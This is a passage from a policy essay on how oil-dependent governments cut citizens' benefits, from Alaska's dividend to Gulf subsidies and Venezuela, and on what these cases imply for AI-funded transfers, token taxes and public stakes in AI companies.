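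Legislators used this freedom to pay less, even though they had to face voters, largely because the state had no other source of money of comparable size once its reserves were nearly gone. Schools, hospitals and the university have employees and users who organise against cuts, as they did in 2019. A new tax would have needed a law, a collection system and a vote that opponents could hold against each legislator. Reducing the dividend has the same effect as charging every resident an equal tax, but nobody has to fill in a tax return or send the state any money.

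Receiving the same payment did not give Alaskans the same interests. A surgeon and a cleaner both like the dividend, but the surgeon would rather lose it than pay a 3% tax on a large income. In 1999 the state still had reserves, and the ballot question did not ask people to choose between the dividend and a tax. The 83% who voted no could therefore include people who would later disagree about that choice. It is harder to say how much richer voters influenced the later decision to cut the dividend. Many Alaskans on modest incomes also oppose an income tax, perhaps because they do not trust the legislature to spend the money well or expect it to raise the rate later.

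The loss was also easy to underestimate, because people are less likely to miss $2,700 they never had than a payment that stops. The $1,022 they received in 2016 was more than they had received in 2013, when the state paid the full formula. After 2016, the gap between the formula amount and the dividend grew mostly because the formula amount rose with the stock market while the dividend did not.

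Yet Alaska has paid a dividend every year since 1982, through two collapses in the oil price, a financial crisis and a pandemic. The last oil collapse also led to cuts at state agencies, whose general fund spending in fiscal year 2026 was 16.6% lower than in 2015 after inflation, according to the Legislative Finance Division's *Alaska Budget Update* (2026). The dividend fell far more, by about 64% between 2015 and 2025, but no legislature has abolished it. In the leanest years, 2016, 2017, 2020, 2021 and 2025, it was between $992 and $1,114. Politicians seem to treat about $1,000 as the least they can pay, and that sum buys less each year.

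## What the cases show about bargaining and which benefits lasted

Alaska has paid a dividend every year since 2016, but usually a much smaller one than before. Most other governments under strain also shrank benefits instead of abolishing them. Citizens who objected were more likely to get something new, such as cash or a promise of jobs, than to get back what they had lost. The last column of the table shows the situation about five years after each cut.

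| Case and benefit cut | Resistance | Concession | About five years later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saudi Arabia, 2016: public employees' allowances | Online complaints, calls for protests | Full restoration within seven months | Kept |
| Saudi Arabia, 2016–18: cheap energy, no sales tax | Online complaints | Citizen's Account; temporary allowance | Cheap energy gone, VAT at 15%; Citizen's Account kept its value |
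| Kuwait, 2016: public pay and household electricity (planned cuts) | Oil strike, votes in the assembly | Exemption for citizens' homes; pay scheme never passed | Both kept |
| Kuwait, 2016: cheap petrol | Court case, bargaining in the assembly | Promise of free litres | Higher price remained; little sign of the free litres |
| Oman, 2016–18: cheap petrol, public hiring | Protests at ministries | Price cap, then a subsidy card; promised jobs | Smaller fuel subsidy; new job protests in 2021 |
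| Bahrain, 2015–16: cheap meat and fuel | Questions in parliament | Small cash payment for meat | Old prices not restored |
| Iran, 2010: cheap energy and bread | Truck drivers' protests | Cash for almost everyone | Cash worth 44% of its 2011 value |
| Iran, 2019: cheap petrol | Protests in over 100 towns and cities | None beyond the cash announced with the price rise | Inflation had made petrol very cheap again |
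| Nigeria, 2012: petrol subsidy | General strike | 58% of the increase reversed | Price up by half again; subsidy came and went |
| Jordan, 2012: fuel subsidies | Several days of protest | 70 dinars per person a year | Subsidies and cash both gone |
| Jordan, 2018: high income tax threshold | Strike, mass demonstrations | Softer law, new prime minister | Softer law still in force |
| Palestinian Authority, from 2021: salaries | Strikes | Higher minimum payment | Jobs kept, on about half pay |
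| Alaska, 2016: dividend | Lawsuit, elections | None that lasted | About half its 2014 value |
| Nigeria, 2023: petrol subsidy | Strike called off; protests in 2024 | Higher minimum wage, small cash payments | Too recent |
| Kuwait, from 2024: citizenship itself | Little, since courts cannot review it | Promise of continued benefits for some | Too recent |
| Bahrain, 2026: cheap power for heavy users | Bargaining by members of parliament | Part of the increase reversed | Too recent |
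| Iran, 2026: cheap dollars for importers | Protests that had already begun | Monthly food credit | Too recent |
| Qatar, 2026: operating budgets, foreign aid | None reported | Salaries protected | Too recent |
| Saudi Arabia, 2027: cheap power and water | No open protest | 500 riyals a month for some groups | Too recent |

### Which benefits lasted

Governments reduced cash payments and salaries in several ways, which a simple formula can put on the same scale. For someone who still qualifies, the share of the original value that remains is

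v = n × s / p

where n is the official amount compared with the original one, s is the share of it that the government actually pays, and p is the rise in consumer prices (1.1 if prices are 10% higher).

| Benefit | n | s | p | v |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saudi Citizen's Account, average payment, 2017 to 2025 | 1.65 | 1 | 1.17 | 1.4 |
| Alaska's dividend, 2014 to 2016 | 0.54 | 1 | 1.01 | 0.54 |
| Palestinian salary on half pay, 2021 to 2026 | 1.06 | 0.5 | above 1 | below 0.53 |
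| Iran's cash payment, 2011 to 2015 | 1 | 1 | 2.28 | 0.44 |

Alaskans, Palestinian employees and Iranians all lost about half of their benefit. The Alaskan governor cut it openly with a veto, the Palestinian Authority ran up arrears, and the Iranian government kept the payment fixed while prices rose. Alaskans went to court and Palestinians went on strike, while the slow loss in Iran met less resistance than open attempts to end the payments.

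The formula omits narrower eligibility and lower quality. Narrower eligibility takes the whole benefit from some people and nothing from the rest, so an average would hide the loss. Lower quality is even harder to measure. Palestinian children still have free schooling even though their school week is three days long, as do Jordanians whose state schools have declined.

The following ranking starts with the most durable benefit. It is approximate, since most of the rows depend on a handful of countries.

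| Benefit | Lasted five years | Did not last |
|---|---|---|
| Pay of existing public employees | Saudi Arabia, Kuwait | Palestinian Authority |
| Cheap electricity in citizens' homes | Kuwait, Bahrain, Oman (until 2021) | Saudi Arabia |
| Formula-based dividend | Alaska, compared with the low payment of 2013 | Alaska, compared with 2015 |
| Compensating cash | Saudi Arabia | Iran, Jordan |
| Public jobs for new graduates | Kuwait, for the most part | Oman, Jordan |
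| Cheap petrol | Iran, through inflation | Saudi Arabia, Kuwait, Jordan |

The ranking omits free schools and clinics because almost every government kept them open and free, and there is little comparable evidence on how good they remained. Qataris put them above every other benefit in 2016.

Public pay probably lasted because it is most of a family's income and because employees can organise at work. Young people waiting for a first job have neither advantage. It is harder to explain why cheap household electricity outlasted cheap petrol, since everybody uses both. One difference is that a government can use meters to charge citizens' homes less than flats or businesses, so it can raise prices for other customers first. At petrol stations, it needs cards or rations to do the same.

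Inflation reduces the real value of a fixed cash payment, which saves the government money, but it increases the subsidy on a good sold at a fixed price. If petrol costs 100 to supply and sells for 60, the subsidy is 40. If the supply cost rises by 10% and the price stays the same, the subsidy rises to 50, an increase of 25%. Cheap fuel therefore tends to keep its value until the government can no longer afford it, and then to lose much of that value suddenly.

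### Fuel prices and riots around the world

Michael Ross, Chad Hazlett and Paasha Mahdavi collected monthly petrol prices for 157 countries from 2003 to 2015. They used the "price-gap" method, which compares each price with the international cost of supply and treats any excess as a net tax and any shortfall as a net subsidy. The Center for Global Development reports that 95% of the subsidies by this measure were in 22 countries, all oil exporters. Net taxes on petrol rose in 83 countries over the period and fell in 46.

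Martinez-Alvarez, Hazlett and colleagues (2022) later used such data to study how much individual leaders matter. In countries with large subsidies, leaders sometimes raised prices sharply, but subsidies returned to their earlier level within a year in 62% of cases and within five years in 87%. Iran after 2010 and Nigeria after 2012 fit this pattern. The Gulf monarchies after 2014 were better at keeping prices up, though the data end too early to include most of their reforms.

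In *An exploration of the association between fuel subsidies and fuel riots*, McCulloch, Natalini and colleagues (2022) found that fuel prices can also cause riots. They searched English-language news for violent unrest over fuel prices, subsidies or shortages and found it in 41 countries between 2005 and 2018. India had riots in seven of those years and Indonesia in five. They then compared months with and without riots in the same country, allowing for economic growth, corruption, civil freedom and other influences.

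A 10% price rise in the previous month was associated with 23% higher odds of a riot. World oil prices had no clear effect once domestic prices were taken into account, so their effect depended on how governments passed them on. Energy exporters were more likely to fix prices. Fixed prices led to larger subsidies, and to larger price rises when governments could no longer afford those subsidies. McCulloch and colleagues conclude that governments that fix prices to protect people from shocks can end up with more unrest.

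The risk of a riot in any one month is still very small. Under this model, Nigeria's 117% price rise in January 2012 would have multiplied the odds by about twelve (e^(1.17 × 2.109)). In a country with average risk, that would raise the chance of a riot that month from about 0.16% to 2%. The estimate is only illustrative, because few countries have raised prices so much at once, but it suggests that price alone does not explain why so many Nigerians protested. The riot count also misses riots that the English-language press did not report, and it excludes peaceful protest, such as a petition in Kuwait or a quiet picket in Muscat.

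### Why Gulf rulers could raise energy prices

Gulf rulers were short of money during the long oil slump after 1986, but they mostly kept energy cheap. Saudi Arabia raised petrol prices in 1995 and 1999, then cut them in 2006 once it had money. Krane's claim in *Subsidy Reform and Tax Increases in the Rentier Middle East* that none of the six monarchies raised energy prices between 1986 and 2004 is therefore too strong. Krane asks why so many governments acted after 2010 when they had held back before.

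His answer begins with the growth in demand that cheap energy caused. Energy use in the Middle East grew by almost 6% a year for four decades after 1973, compared with 2% worldwide. At those rates, it would have risen about tenfold in the region and little more than doubled worldwide. Citizens bought large cars and built houses that needed constant cooling, and power stations burned oil and gas that the state could otherwise have exported. The subsidy was therefore reducing the income that paid for it, which would explain why Iran in 2010 and Dubai in 2011 raised prices when oil was still expensive.

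It explains why rulers wanted to raise prices better than it explains why they succeeded. According to Krane, most governments answered complaints with more repression, including of people who criticised them online. They also tried to avoid provoking their citizens. Krane and his colleague Shih Yu Hung wrote in *End of the 'big oil giveaway' is underway in the Persian Gulf* (2016) that rulers had shielded citizens from the worst of the increases and were wary of people who could now organise by phone. Dubai may also have helped by showing its neighbours that a ruler could raise prices and stay in power.

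Governments often combined repression with compensation, so it is hard to say which mattered more. The Saudi government compensated citizens before the price rises of January 2018, while it was also arresting critics. The payments were expensive, and they may have been unnecessary if repression alone was enough.

### What gave citizens leverage

Rulers made concessions fastest when they feared revolt. Oman's sultans promised jobs within days or weeks of protests in 2011 and 2021, and many Gulf rulers raised spending in 2011 before anyone had protested. But Iran's government faced far larger protests in 2019 and kept its new petrol price after security forces killed at least 300 people. Bahrain's rulers also relied on force in 2011. Protest seems to work best when rulers prefer spending to force, which depends partly on whether spending can meet the protesters' demands. Omanis mostly asked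 for work, whereas many Iranians wanted a different political system.

The size of the payment may also matter. *Sharing Oil Rents and Political Violence* (Cordella and Onder, 2020) uses a mathematical model of a government deciding how much oil income to hand over. In the model, large transfers can prevent conflict, but small ones can trigger it. One plausible reason is that a small transfer gives the government's opponents more to fight with, while most of the oil money still goes to whoever takes power. Payments directly to people prevent conflict best, though payments to regional governments allow people to consume more overall.

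In the model, the government may also break promises to pay transfers that would be best for everyone when promised, because only some of them are still in its interest later. Some of the transfers it would keep paying avert conflict by strengthening a repressive regime.

Iran's record is limited evidence for the model's main result. A large payment accompanied calm in 2010 and a small one accompanied riots in 2019, which fits the result, but the model concerns sharing oil income rather than compensating people for higher petrol prices, and sanctions had made Iranians much poorer by 2019. Nigeria paid very few people after removing its petrol subsidy in 2023 and did not face a general strike over it.

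Workers in vital industries have an advantage over other protesters because they can cut off the government's income. In Nigeria in 2012, the threat of stopping oil production was enough to bring negotiations. Kuwait's oil workers did cut production in 2016, but they returned to work without a written promise. A much longer strike in Venezuela failed. Oil managers and workers stopped most production for about two months from December 2002 to try to force President Hugo Chávez from office. He brought in replacements, dismissed some 18,000 employees and gained firmer control of the oil company. He had little to offer the strikers because they wanted him gone, but the strike shows that a government can outlast even a strike that cuts off its main income.

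Parliaments protected benefits best when a cut needed their approval. Kuwait's parliament had to approve cuts to household electricity benefits, but not to petrol benefits. In Bahrain, members of parliament tried to question a minister over fuel prices in 2016, and it soon became harder for them to question any minister. Courts offered even less protection, since those in Kuwait and Alaska ended up leaving the decision to politicians.

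Elections had limited effect on lasting benefits. Alaskans elected a governor in 2018 who had promised full dividends, and Kuwait's opposition made large gains in 2016, yet the old dividend and the old petrol price did not return. Voters may have had more influence over one-off payments. Nigeria's government doubled its monthly cash payment to poor households less than three months before a presidential election, though it could also cite higher oil income.

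Saudi public employees won the clearest reversal of cuts of any group without a strike, a court ruling or a vote, perhaps because the king needed their goodwill while he was changing the succession. In 2020, however, they permanently lost their cost-of-living allowance. Palestinian leaders depend at least as much on their employees, especially the police, but cannot pay them with taxes that Israel withholds.

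### Shifting the cost to foreigners

Several governments protected citizens by charging foreign residents more or excluding them from compensation. Kuwait and Bahrain charge most foreigners more than citizens for electricity. In Bahrain, they pay about six times as much for 5,000 units. Jordan and Saudi Arabia reserved most of their compensation for citizens. Most foreigners in the Gulf need a job to stay, and those who complain can lose both the job and the right to stay.

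Kuwait's government can gain a lot by shifting costs to foreigners, who make up most of the country's residents, while Nigeria's can gain almost nothing. Even in the Gulf, employers may have to raise wages to keep foreign staff, which passes part of the cost back to citizens who own businesses or hire domestic workers.

Once benefits depend on citizenship, the government can also save money by reducing the number of citizens. Tens of thousands of Kuwaitis have lost their citizenship since 2024, while the price of electricity for citizens has stayed the same.

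Alaska did the reverse, probably without meaning to. Cutting the dividend took money only from residents, while nonresidents who work there still pay no state income tax.

### Does paying no tax silence citizens?

Kuwaitis pay no income tax, yet they fought over electricity, petrol and pay. Nigerians who contributed little to the budget brought much of the economy to a halt, and Alaskans voted heavily to protect their dividend. People who pay little or no tax clearly still make demands of their governments. They may demand less than they would if they were taxed, and researchers have tested this with experiments in poorer countries.

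In 2013 Laura Paler published one of the first such experiments, carried out with nearly 1,900 people in a poor Indonesian district. She led some to think of the local government's money as coming from their taxes, and others to think of it as a windfall. She also gave some people information about how the government spent it. According to the summary in *Public Resources and Accountability* (Alvarado, Ahmed and colleagues, 2024), people in the tax group were more willing to monitor the budget. They were also more willing to punish leaders, but only if they had little information about spending. Thinking about taxes did not make them participate more in politics or feel more powerful.

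When people did receive information about spending, those in the windfall group were as intolerant of misuse as those in the tax group. This suggests that secrecy about oil budgets may cause some of the harm that scholars attribute to the lack of taxes. FORRT's *Keeping the Public Purse*, an entry in a database of replications, reports that later researchers reran the analysis and reproduced seven of the eight claims they checked.

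A larger project in Ghana and Uganda found no difference even at the start. In *On Revenues and Accountability*, de la Cuesta, Milner and colleagues (2018) told representative samples of citizens that the government was about to receive a large sum, and gave everyone in a country the same figure. Interviewers randomly varied whether they said the money would come from taxes, oil or foreign aid. Some people heard instead about aid to a private organisation. The interviewers then invited people to sign a petition against corruption, send a text message or give money to a group that monitors the government.

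More than half signed and about half gave money, whatever the source of the revenue. People who paid income tax responded the same way as those who did not. More than 500 members of parliament took part in a similar experiment and also saw little difference between taxes, oil and aid. The published version, *Oil and Aid Revenue Produce Equal Demands for Accountability as Taxes* (2019), suggests two explanations: citizens feel all public money belongs to them, and many barely notice the taxes they pay because VAT is hidden in prices.

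Hearing about a tax is very different from paying one, so de la Cuesta, Martin and colleagues (2020) also used a game in *Foreign aid, oil revenues, and political accountability*. A player in the role of Citizen earned 5 coins. Another player, the Leader, received 10 coins labelled as oil or aid money and decided how many to share. The Citizen could then pay 1 coin to make the Leader lose 4. In the tax version, the Citizen earned 10 coins and had to hand over 5, which the researchers doubled for the Leader. In every version, the Citizen therefore had 5 coins and the Leader had 10 before the Leader shared any.

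Citizens who had paid the tax demanded more from the Leader before they would refrain from punishment, a statistically significant but modest difference. They behaved the same whether the money came from oil or aid. *Taxation, Loss Aversion, and Accountability* (Martin 2014) describes earlier games in Uganda in which a tax raised willingness to punish by 12% overall and by 30% in the group with the most experience of paying tax. Martin attributes this to loss aversion, since the tax takes away something people have already earned.

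The same feeling may be possible without a tax. In *Owning It*, de la Cuesta, Martin and colleagues (2020) told some players that part of the oil or aid money belonged to the Citizen. Those players punished selfish Leaders about as much as taxpayers did. If this carries over to politics, a government that calls oil money the people's property, as Alaska's does, gives citizens some of the motivation that taxes are supposed to provide. A ruler can also do the opposite by claiming the oil as his own, as Uganda's president, Yoweri Museveni, has done in speaking of "my oil".

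Alvarado and colleagues had less success when they tried this in Peruvian districts that receive mining revenue. Their messages slightly strengthened people's sense of owning local tax revenue, but not mining revenue. People who felt more ownership said they would monitor the government more, but did nothing that took effort. Contrary to what advocates of taxation hope for, among people willing to write to the mayor, those who heard about taxes were more likely to ask for personal favours than those who heard about mining.

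The strongest evidence for the tax argument comes from Jonathan Weigel's study of an actual property tax campaign in a Congolese city, which collected the tax in randomly chosen neighbourhoods. Political participation, such as attending public meetings, was about 5 percentage points higher in the taxed neighbourhoods than in the others. However, only about one household in nine there paid, and Alvarado and colleagues think people were responding to what the tax collectors' visits showed them, which was that the state was more capable than they had thought and so more worth making demands of. The type of tax probably matters as well. De la Cuesta, Martin and colleagues (2020) argue in a paper on VAT that direct taxes produce much more popular pressure than taxes people hardly notice. Most of the new taxes in the Gulf are the less noticeable kind.

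None of these experiments took place in a Gulf monarchy, and none asked people to defend a benefit. Sending a text message in Accra is much safer than organising a strike in Riyadh. Above all, the experiments test whether taxes change what citizens want, while the older argument was partly about what rulers need. A king who had to ask an assembly for money could not ignore it. According to Michael Herb, whom Alvarado and colleagues cite, medieval and early modern assemblies had this power because they helped to collect the taxes. A modern government that collects VAT through shops does not need that help. The experiments therefore weaken the claim that oil makes citizens passive, but leave open whether it makes rulers freer to ignore them.

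### Venezuela and the limits of the comparison

Thirteen of the episodes in the first table are old enough to judge. Five possible sources of leverage, each present or absent, give 32 combinations, so most combinations have no example. Several causes also changed at once in almost every country. For example, Kuwait's rulers suspended parliament and gained the power to borrow, and Saudi Arabia's crown prince removed his rivals before the cuts of 2020.

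Another problem is that all of these countries had generous benefits to cut, which leaves out places like Equatorial Guinea, where the ruling circle kept most of the oil money. Most also still had substantial revenue, savings or foreign support when they made their cuts. In a ranking based on these countries, a government's ability to pay could be mistaken for its citizens' ability to bargain.

Venezuela provided large benefits and then lost nearly all its means of paying for them. Oil supplied about 95% of its export earnings when the price collapsed in 2014. Chávez, who died in 2013, had spent the boom on free clinics, subsidised food and social programmes, while saving little and borrowing heavily. Under his successor, Nicolás Maduro, the economy shrank roughly three-quarters by 2020, and more than seven million people eventually left the country. Falling oil prices started the crisis,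 but mismanagement of the oil company had begun earlier, and American sanctions worsened the crisis from 2017.

Venezuelans tried most of the methods that had worked elsewhere. In December 2015 they gave the opposition two-thirds of the seats in parliament, but the supreme court blocked most of what parliament did. More than 100 people died during months of protest in 2017, and Maduro stayed in office. He gave military officers control of food imports and the oil company, which suggests that armed supporters kept some bargaining power after voters and workers had lost theirs.

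Petrol in Venezuela remained almost free until 2020. Governments had been afraid to raise its price since 1989, when increases in petrol prices and bus fares set off riots in which hundreds died. Judged by price alone, the subsidy was one of the most durable anywhere, but refineries were breaking down and drivers could queue for days to fill a tank. In June 2020 the government introduced a ration at a low price and charged 50 US cents a litre for the rest.

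Health care also remained free in law, but maternal deaths rose by 65% in 2016, according to the health ministry. Maduro dismissed the minister after she published the figures. Food aid came to depend on local committees, many of them run by government supporters, so people who needed food had a reason not to criticize the government.

Public pay, the most durable benefit in the Gulf, did no better. The government repeatedly raised the minimum wage, but prices rose by about 130,000% in 2018 alone, and by 2020 the monthly wage was worth only a few dollars. Public employees therefore seem to stay at the top of the ranking only while the government still has money to share out. When it has almost none, they can lose the value of their salaries as completely as they can lose a fuel subsidy, even if the government never cuts their pay.

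## What the cases imply for transfers funded by AI

Venezuela's government lost most of the money it had used to pay for benefits. Some writers on artificial intelligence warn of a different danger, that governments will have plenty of money but less and less reason to share it. An AI-funded transfer is a payment to citizens that a government finances by taxing AI companies, computing or AI-generated income, or by owning a share of them. People who lived on such payments would depend on money that did not come from their own taxes, as many Alaskans and Saudis partly do.

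### Why governments might need citizens less

According to the "intelligence curse" argument, which appeared in 2025, governments look after ordinary people for two reasons. Citizens bring in money through their work and taxes, and they can threaten whoever holds power by voting or revolting. If AI could do nearly all jobs better and more cheaply, a tax-funded government would lose the financial reason Luciani described for keeping people healthy and educated. It could tax AI companies instead, and proponents expect it to neglect its people as the worst oil states do.

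Proponents think the effect would be stronger with AI than with oil. An oil state still needs people to staff its ministries and army, whereas AI and robots might eventually do that work too. Oil also runs out, which gives rulers some reason to develop other industries, but AI income need not run out. And a country that taxed its AI companies heavily to support everyone might fall behind its rivals. In 2022 taxes on companies supplied 11.5% of government revenue in the average member of the OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies. If that share rose towards the share Saudi Arabia gets from oil, proponents would take it as a sign that the curse had begun.

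*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) makes a related argument about governments, the economy and culture. People influence all three deliberately, for instance by voting or boycotting a product, but also because these systems depend on their participation. Pay for labour makes up about 60% of American GDP, and soldiers and police can refuse orders. This influence can fade without anyone plotting a takeover, because each company or ministry may have a good reason to replace people with AI, such as keeping up with a competitor.

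Kulveit and colleagues distinguish absolute disempowerment, in which people struggle to meet basic needs, from relative disempowerment, in which they may be richer than today but have little influence. Many Gulf citizens already live in something like relative disempowerment, because they have free clinics but cannot vote out their rulers. A generous transfer could prevent absolute disempowerment without giving people any more influence.

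### Saudi Arabia and Oman are not cases of mass poverty

*Position* (Irwin, Wu and Barez, 2026) uses the comparison with oil states to argue for a tax on the use of AI. It says of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman that "most of their citizens live in abject poverty". It gives no figures, and the claim is wrong for Saudi Arabia and Oman. By 2010, deaths among young children in Oman had fallen far below the regional average. In Saudi Arabia, the full Citizen's Account payment for a couple with three young children is 1,728 riyals a month, or about $3 a day for each person. Before counting any wages, that matches the World Bank's line for extreme poverty, and it would exceed the line after the bank's adjustment for local prices.

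Some Saudis and Omanis are poor, and many foreign workers in both countries are poorer still. Irwin and colleagues are more accurate about Venezuela, although mass poverty there followed the collapse of oil income.

The mistake matters because Saudi Arabia and Oman are among the best evidence against a simple version of the intelligence curse, which predicts that rulers who don't need their citizens' taxes will neglect their citizens. Rulers in both countries hardly needed those taxes and were free to neglect their people, but they had other reasons to spend heavily on them. Equatorial Guinea fits the prediction well.

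### Three objections to relying on revolt

Eibl and Hertog attributed the difference between Oman and Equatorial Guinea to rulers' fear of an organised mass movement. Proponents of the intelligence curse idea accept that this fear has produced welfare states, but they argue against relying on it. They say that rulers who give in still have no lasting incentive to invest in people and can return to repression later, and that AI would help them detect and defeat a revolt.

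Oman's record partly supports the objection about incentives, since the jobs its sultans promised protesters became less secure over time. But the schools and clinics that Qaboos opened stayed free for decades after the revolt ended. So a government can keep providing a benefit after it stops fearing the people who won it, at least while it has money.

When rulers returned to repression, they seldom stopped paying citizens. The Saudi government arrested critics in the year it first paid the Citizen's Account, and Bahrain still sells its citizens very cheap electricity long after crushing the uprising of 2011. In 2019, Iran's government began its promised payments within days of its forces firing on crowds. These examples offer limited reassurance, because all three governments still needed citizens as soldiers, police and officials. Saudi public employees lost their cost-of-living allowance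 in 2020, when the crown prince had less need of their goodwill.

The objection about AI is the most serious of the three, but it is harder to test because every government in these cases needed human soldiers. A mass movement that rulers fear takes years of meetings and messages to build, and a surveillance system could trace them. Kulveit and colleagues add that human security forces can overthrow a government or let others do so. Soldiers and police were among the Saudi employees whose allowances the king restored in 2017. A ruler who could rely on armed drones would have less reason to keep them happy, whatever happened to tax revenue.

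### Taxing the use of AI

Irwin and colleagues propose a token tax, a surcharge on the use of an AI model at the point of sale. A token is a short piece of text, often part of a word, and AI companies commonly charge by the number of tokens a model reads and writes. With a 10% tax, a company that billed a customer $1 would owe the government 10 cents. The money would go to the country where the customer used the model, so even countries without their own AI companies could collect it.

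Cloud companies, which run the computers, would check the token counts. If they could not verify a count, they would apply a standard rate based on average use, and if that failed too, they would examine the system's inner workings. Rates would have to vary by language, because the same sentence can take more tokens in one language than in another. Irwin and colleagues present this as a research agenda and acknowledge open problems, such as what to do about people who run models on their own computers.

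They would exempt AI services that businesses buy as an input, which would remove much of the possible revenue. Even without that exemption, the sums would be modest for now. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had revenue of $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026 (Nolan 2026, *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*). If all of that had come from sales to Americans, a 10% tax would have raised $1.7 billion. Four such quarters would raise about $20 per American.

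Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026), in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, expect token taxes to become less useful as AI improves, though they think such a tax could reduce inequality in the short run. In their model, production needs both physical equipment and thinking, which people or AI can supply. Once AI can do all the thinking, companies can copy the software cheaply, but they still have to build chips, data centres and robots. The owners of that equipment then earn nearly all the income, and a tax on software use raises little in comparison. A dominant AI company might keep its prices high for longer than this implies.

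### Why a profits tax could raise little

In April 2026 OpenAI suggested that governments rely more on taxing capital. According to Fortune (2026), its paper mentions higher taxes on capital gains, corporate income and "sustained AI-driven returns". The paper, *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (OpenAI, 2026), calls its ideas "early and exploratory".

Anthropic's results show the difficulty with taxing profits. The last two rows of the table are calculations that compare a tax on operating profit at the 21% US federal corporate rate with a 5% tax on revenue.

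| Billions of dollars | April to June 2026 | July to September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 11.6 | 17.0 |
| Operating expenses | 10.6 | 17.5 |
| Operating result | 0.97 profit | 0.57 loss |
| 21% tax on operating profit | 0.20 | 0 |
| 5% tax on revenue | 0.58 | 0.85 |

Revenue grew by 47% in three months, but costs grew faster, mainly because Anthropic bought expensive computing under short-term contracts. A tax on revenue would have raised more than before, but a tax on operating profit would have raised nothing. Anthropic would have had an operating profit of about $1.4 billion if its expenses had not included $2 billion in non-cash charges for a programme that matches employees' donations to charity. Taxable profit can differ a good deal from operating profit, so the amount a profits tax raises depends heavily on which costs the law lets a company deduct.

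OpenAI was much further from making a profit. In the second quarter its revenue was $6.7 billion and its operating loss was $12.3 billion, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic’s revenue passed OpenAI’s for the first time last quarter*. Some of the money that AI companies spend becomes profit for the firms that sell them chips and computing. Governments can tax that profit too, but those firms may be in other countries. A tax on revenue raises money even from companies without profits, though it adds to their losses and may raise prices for customers.

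### Public stakes in AI companies

A government that owns shares can gain from a company's growth before the company makes a profit. In June 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders introduced a bill to create a public fund with half the stock of the largest American AI companies. *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund* (Office of Senator Bernie Sanders) describes a one-time 50% tax payable in shares. Fortune (2026) reports that the tax would apply to AI companies with annual sales above $200 million. The president would nominate, and the Senate confirm, a seven-person commission that could use the shares to vote against decisions it considered harmful.

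Sanders's office estimates that the fund would be worth $7 trillion and could pay out 5% a year, or $350 billion, which is slightly over $1,000 for each American. If the money came from dividends, private shareholders would receive the same amount on their half of the stock, so the companies would have to pay out about $700 billion a year. Otherwise the fund would have to sell shares, which would shrink the public's stake. The office also says the companies, not the federal government, would bear any losses. The government would have paid nothing for its shares, but payments to Americans set at 5% of the shares' value would halve if the share price did.

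President Donald Trump was also considering a public stake. *Trump eyes public stake in $850bn OpenAI as Sanders wants 50%* (Stan, 2026) reported in June that he would meet AI companies to discuss the idea, but that no legal mechanism for it existed. David Sacks, Trump's former "AI czar", opposed Sanders's plan and warned against nationalisation (Ma, 2026, *Former AI czar calls Sanders’ proposal for government equity a ‘stupidity tax’*).

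OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, then suggested a much smaller stake. *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government* (Moon, 2026) cites a Financial Times report that leading AI companies would each give the government 5% of their equity. At the valuations Sanders's office used, these stakes would be worth about $700 billion, and a 5% annual payout would give each American around $100. Tom's Hardware reports that Google, Meta and Anthropic had not indicated they would take part. Vice President JD Vance said Trump preferred equity to cash payments.

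Canada, the United Kingdom, South Korea and Saudi Arabia are also planning AI funds (Fortune, 2026). But a public fund does not have to pay citizens anything. Alaska's constitution protects its fund, yet the state's supreme court let a governor halve the dividend.

Zuckerman (2026), in *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*, suggests that AI companies may want the government as a shareholder as insurance against regulation, Chinese competition and their struggle to make a profit. A government that used AI dividends to pay voters would have a reason to protect the companies' profits, even when those voters would be better off with stricter rules or cheaper AI.

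### Universal basic capital and company pledges

Under universal basic capital, each citizen would have a right to a share of the income from capital, so politicians would not have to set a payment every year. Growiec and colleagues consider it one of the most promising designs. The payments would automatically grow with the stock of capital, and wide ownership would reduce inequality in wealth as well as income. They add that people must not be able to sell their shares, or ownership would become concentrated again. A tax on capital could finance equally large payments, but owners of capital would have an incentive to move their money abroad and to lobby for payments that grew more slowly than their profits.

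Universal basic capital is still mostly an academic proposal. Noema's *OpenAI Proposes A ‘Social Contract’ For The Intelligence Age* reports that OpenAI's April paper came close to it by calling for a "Public Wealth Fund" that would benefit every citizen, including people with no investments. A citizen with legal title to a share might have a stronger claim in court than Alaskans had to their dividend. Legislators could still tax the payments, and a government can take away citizenship, as Kuwait's has done.

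Companies could share their profits voluntarily instead. Altman's 5% proposal is the closest thing to a large pledge of this kind in 2026, but he proposed it for the whole industry and did not commit OpenAI to acting alone. OpenAI had earlier capped its investors' returns and promised anything above the cap to its non-profit parent, but it dropped the cap when it restructured in 2025. Most citizens could do nothing about that change because they had no vote in the company and no contract with it.

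### How productive AI would have to be

*When Do AI Gains Become Broadly Shareable?* (Nayebi, 2025) estimates how much AI would have to improve to pay for a transfer of 11% of American GDP, enough to give each adult $12,000 a year. Sanders's $350 billion would be a little over 1% of GDP.

The model divides the economy into tasks that machines can do, assumed to be 42% of the total, and tasks that still require people. Better AI raises output in the first group, but the economy continues to need the human work. Operating costs use up 60% of the gross income from AI, and the government captures part of the rest through taxes or ownership. With those assumptions, Nayebi's result simplifies to

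γ = 5.6 × [(b / 0.11) × (0.145 / Θ)]^0.66

where γ is how many times more productive AI must be at those tasks than existing automation, b is the transfer as a share of GDP, and Θ is the share of AI income that the government captures. The current American figure for Θ is 14.5%, based on what companies actually pay in federal tax.

| Share the government captures | Transfer of 11% of GDP | Transfer of 5% of GDP |
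|---|---|---|
| 9% (the UAE's corporate tax rate) | 7.7 times | 4.6 times |
| 14.5% (United States) | 5.6 times | 3.3 times |
| 33% | 3.2 times | 1.9 times |

Raising the American share to a third would therefore reduce the necessary improvement by more than 40%. Nationalising everything would reduce it further, to about 1.6 times for the larger transfer, but each further increase in the share would help less. The UAE's governments could capture more than its low tax rate suggests, because Abu Dhabi also earns income from large investment funds.

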